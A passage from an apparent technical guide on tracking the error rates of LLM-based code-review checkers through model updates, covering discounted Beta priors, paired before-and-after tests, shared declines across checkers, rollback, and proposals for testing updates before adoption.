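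- A bug in how Codex chose tokens could make it switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.
- More sessions were using compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with its own summary. Tests confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session.

The last of these came partly from how people used Codex. A rise in complaints can therefore reflect longer conversations, a server fault or both.

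Sometimes the provider deliberately substitutes another model. In August 2026, ChatGPT users who inspected data from OpenAI's servers reported that requests for GPT-5.6 had gone to the smaller GPT-5.5-mini without notice, as in the forum thread *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026). In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a reply apparently from OpenAI staff says the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, so some of the substitutions may have been policy rather than a fault. The effect on a checker is the same in either case, so operators have reason to record the model name the server returns as well as the one they requested.

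### What an update does to old verdicts

A model update in effect creates a different component, so the operators must decide whether to keep the old component's verdicts at full weight, keep them at reduced weight, or discard them. Suppose their knowledge of a checker is equivalent to 20 verdicts with 2 wrong, or Beta(2, 18). Halving both numbers gives Beta(1, 9), which keeps the expected error rate at 10% but gives that estimate the weight of only 10 verdicts. If the operators discard everything, they start again from Beta(1, 1), which treats all error rates as equally likely.

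The table shows the estimated error rate after ten new verdicts, followed by the chance that the true rate exceeds 25%.

| Old verdicts | Starting point | 1 wrong of 10 | 4 wrong of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | Beta(2, 18) | 10%, chance 1% | 20%, chance 23% |
| Half weight | Beta(1, 9) | 10%, chance 3% | 25%, chance 47% |
| Discarded | Beta(1, 1) | 17%, chance 20% | 42%, chance 89% |

Giving verdicts from before the model update full weight makes a real decline look milder than it is, while discarding them makes the operators suspicious of a checker after two normal weeks. Half weight is a reasonable compromise here, but the right discount depends on how much updates usually change a checker.

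The discount on the old record depends on how much an update typically changes the error rate. If the old record is worth S verdicts with an error rate of p, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/(S + 1). An update that typically changes the error rate by τ adds τ² to this variance. Halving the record from Beta(2, 18) to Beta(1, 9) corresponds to a τ of about six percentage points. With the same τ, a record worth 100 verdicts shrinks to about 18, and even an infinite record shrinks to about 22. Halving therefore gives too much weight to the old record of a checker with a long history. Operators can estimate τ by measuring how much error rates change across several updates and subtracting the variation expected by chance.

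Sequential tests and control charts should restart from zero after a model update but keep the same acceptable and unacceptable error rates, so that a decline does not shift the baseline. However, if the provider updates the model every month, a test may restart before it reaches a decision, because each version of a checker receives about 22 verdicts and Wald's test takes 26 to 28 on average.

Silent updates are harder because the operators don't know when to restart. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a hidden change. But they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so a single failure is weak evidence. Running a fixed set of cases every week gives the operators a better chance of working out when a silent change happened.

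### Running both versions on the same items

When the old version is still available, the quickest way to assess an update is to run both versions on the same items. Suppose the operators take 200 past code changes for which experts have decided what a checker should report. A version is right on an item if it reports exactly what the experts decided.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
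|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The 182 items on which the versions did equally well or badly carry no information about which is better. Of the other 18, 14 got worse and 4 improved. If the update made no difference, each of these 18 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more getting worse is then

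(3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1)/2^18 = 4,048/262,144 ≈ 1.5%

This is a one-sided exact test, since it counts only results at least this bad for the new version. If the operators had tested each version on its own set of 200 code changes and seen the same totals, 20 and 30 errors, the corresponding chance would be about 9%. Pairing helps because a hard code change is hard for both versions, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

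Pairing can also save expert time. If nobody has settled the right answers in advance, experts need to judge only the items where the two versions' reports differ. The test can give a p-value below 5% only if one version is right and the other wrong on at least five items. If there are exactly five, the new version must be the wrong one on all of them.

Comparing a new model version with the old version's stored results is misleading if the test items are all cases the old version got right. No item can improve, so even an unchanged model will look worse if its answers vary from run to run. Operators should instead choose items without regard to the old version's success and run both versions afresh. If they expect unannounced updates, they should store the old version's results on a random set of items in advance.

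A result of 1.5% is good evidence that the update made the checker worse. But the new error rate on these items is 15%, well below the 25% at which the checker would count as bad. The result is a reason to delay the update or adapt the checker's prompt, but not to retire the checker.

### A decline shared by many checkers

An update can also make every checker slightly worse without triggering any checker's own alarm. In the earlier four-week example, the 12 checkers gave 24 wrong verdicts out of 240. Suppose each checker gives ten verdicts in the two weeks after an update, and the numbers of wrong verdicts per checker are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

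None of them fails Wald's test, since failing takes five wrong verdicts out of ten. But together they have 22 wrong verdicts out of 120, so the agent's error rate has risen from 10% to 18%. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

A hierarchical model can represent this with one extra term. It works with the logarithm of the odds of an error, which keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100%:

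log-odds after = log-odds before + common shift + the checker's own shift

The common shift is the same for all 12 checkers. Their odds of an error were 24/216 before the update and 22/98 afterward, about twice as high. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.32. If the operators expect common shifts to be centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the new data get a weight of 71% and the estimate becomes 0.50, which would raise a 10% error rate to about 15.5%. The probability that the common shift is above zero is about 97%.

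The checker with four wrong verdicts now looks less unusual. A checker with a 10% error rate has a 1.3% chance of getting four or more verdicts wrong out of ten, but at a 15.5% error rate the chance is 5.5%. With 12 checkers at that higher rate, at least one would get four or more wrong about half the time. The 12 checkers' error counts also vary about as much as chance predicts, so there is no sign that the update hurt some checkers more than others.

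Stricter reviewers or harder code changes, as well as the model update, could raise error rates across several checkers at once. Running the old and new model versions on the same past items isolates the effect of the update, because the items and their correct answers stay the same. Any checkers that run on a different model can serve as a comparison group, since stricter reviewers would raise these checkers' error rates too, but the update would not.

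### Rollback before retirement

If a shared decline follows an update, the operators should first consider rolling back to the earlier version. Suppose each of the 12 checkers reports 50 findings a week. A rise in the agent's error rate from 10% to 15.5% adds about 33 wrong findings a week, and a rollback removes all of them without losing a checker. Retiring the worst checker, even if its error rate really is 25%, would remove only 12 or 13 wrong findings a week, along with three times as many right ones, and the other 11 checkers would still be worse than before.

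A rollback also helps identify the cause. If the error rates recover, the update was probably responsible. If one checker's error rate stays high on the old version, that checker has a problem of its own, and the case for retiring it is stronger. An operator who retires checkers before rolling back loses this information and may remove some that would have recovered. As the skill experiments showed, a decision to retire a component under one model often doesn't hold under another.

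A rollback is harder to justify if the new version is much better at other work. Anthropic gave its code reviewer the change that had caused the lost reasoning, along with the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. An operator who returned every checker to the older model to fix a small rise in errors could miss bugs like that one. If the software allows it, operators can keep the old model for only the checkers that do worse with the new one.

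Operators sometimes can't roll back, because the provider has withdrawn the old version or the fault is on the provider's servers. They may still be able to avoid the fault by switching platforms or changing a setting. In 2025, the routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% through Google's Vertex AI, compared with the overall peak of 16%. In spring 2026, Claude Code users could raise the thinking setting themselves. If operators can't avoid the fault, they should try repairing the prompts for the new model before retiring the component.

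### Proposals for testing updates before adoption

Chishti and colleagues propose that operators test a new model version before use, as they would any other software update. The operator writes rules for acceptable behavior, groups the tests by type of risk, and blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, output in a fixed format must be correct every time, and security tests must find no violations. Grouping the tests matters because a better overall average can hide a failure in one group.

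They tried this only on a small scale, with 25 prompts covering login functions, data checking and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models through the public website. Database and login functions stayed stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict format did not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. The trial shows that sorted tests can find such problems. It didn't involve a live agent, so it provides no evidence that blocking updates reduces failures.

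Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition. Chance can have a large effect on which versions pass. If the operator runs each of a group's eight prompts five times and requires all 40 runs to succeed, the rule would block a version with a 1% failure rate about a third of the time and let through a version with a 5% failure rate 13% of the time. A paired test against the old version avoids some of this problem because it checks whether the update made things worse, which requires no fixed pass rate.

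Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on two sets of cases, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects new conditions. They measure drift as the share of requests on which two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or asking a person. They did not try this proposal. The measure finds cases worth inspecting, but it doesn't show whether results improved or worsened. Applied to right and wrong results in the paired example, it would be 18 of 200, or 9%, whether 14 items had worsened and 4 improved or the reverse. Because the measure compares only kinds of outcome, it also misses an answer that changes from right to wrong, so Abbas and colleagues advise scoring correctness separately.

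After the 2026 faults, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might reduce quality, it also plans a waiting period and a gradual release. Operators can copy the gradual release by sending a random half of their code changes to the new version. At 60 verdicts a week, detecting a rise from 10% to 25% across the whole agent would take about 160 verdicts, or less than three weeks, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss. Detecting a rise to 15.5% would take about 900 verdicts, or 15 weeks, and the provider may have changed the model again by then.
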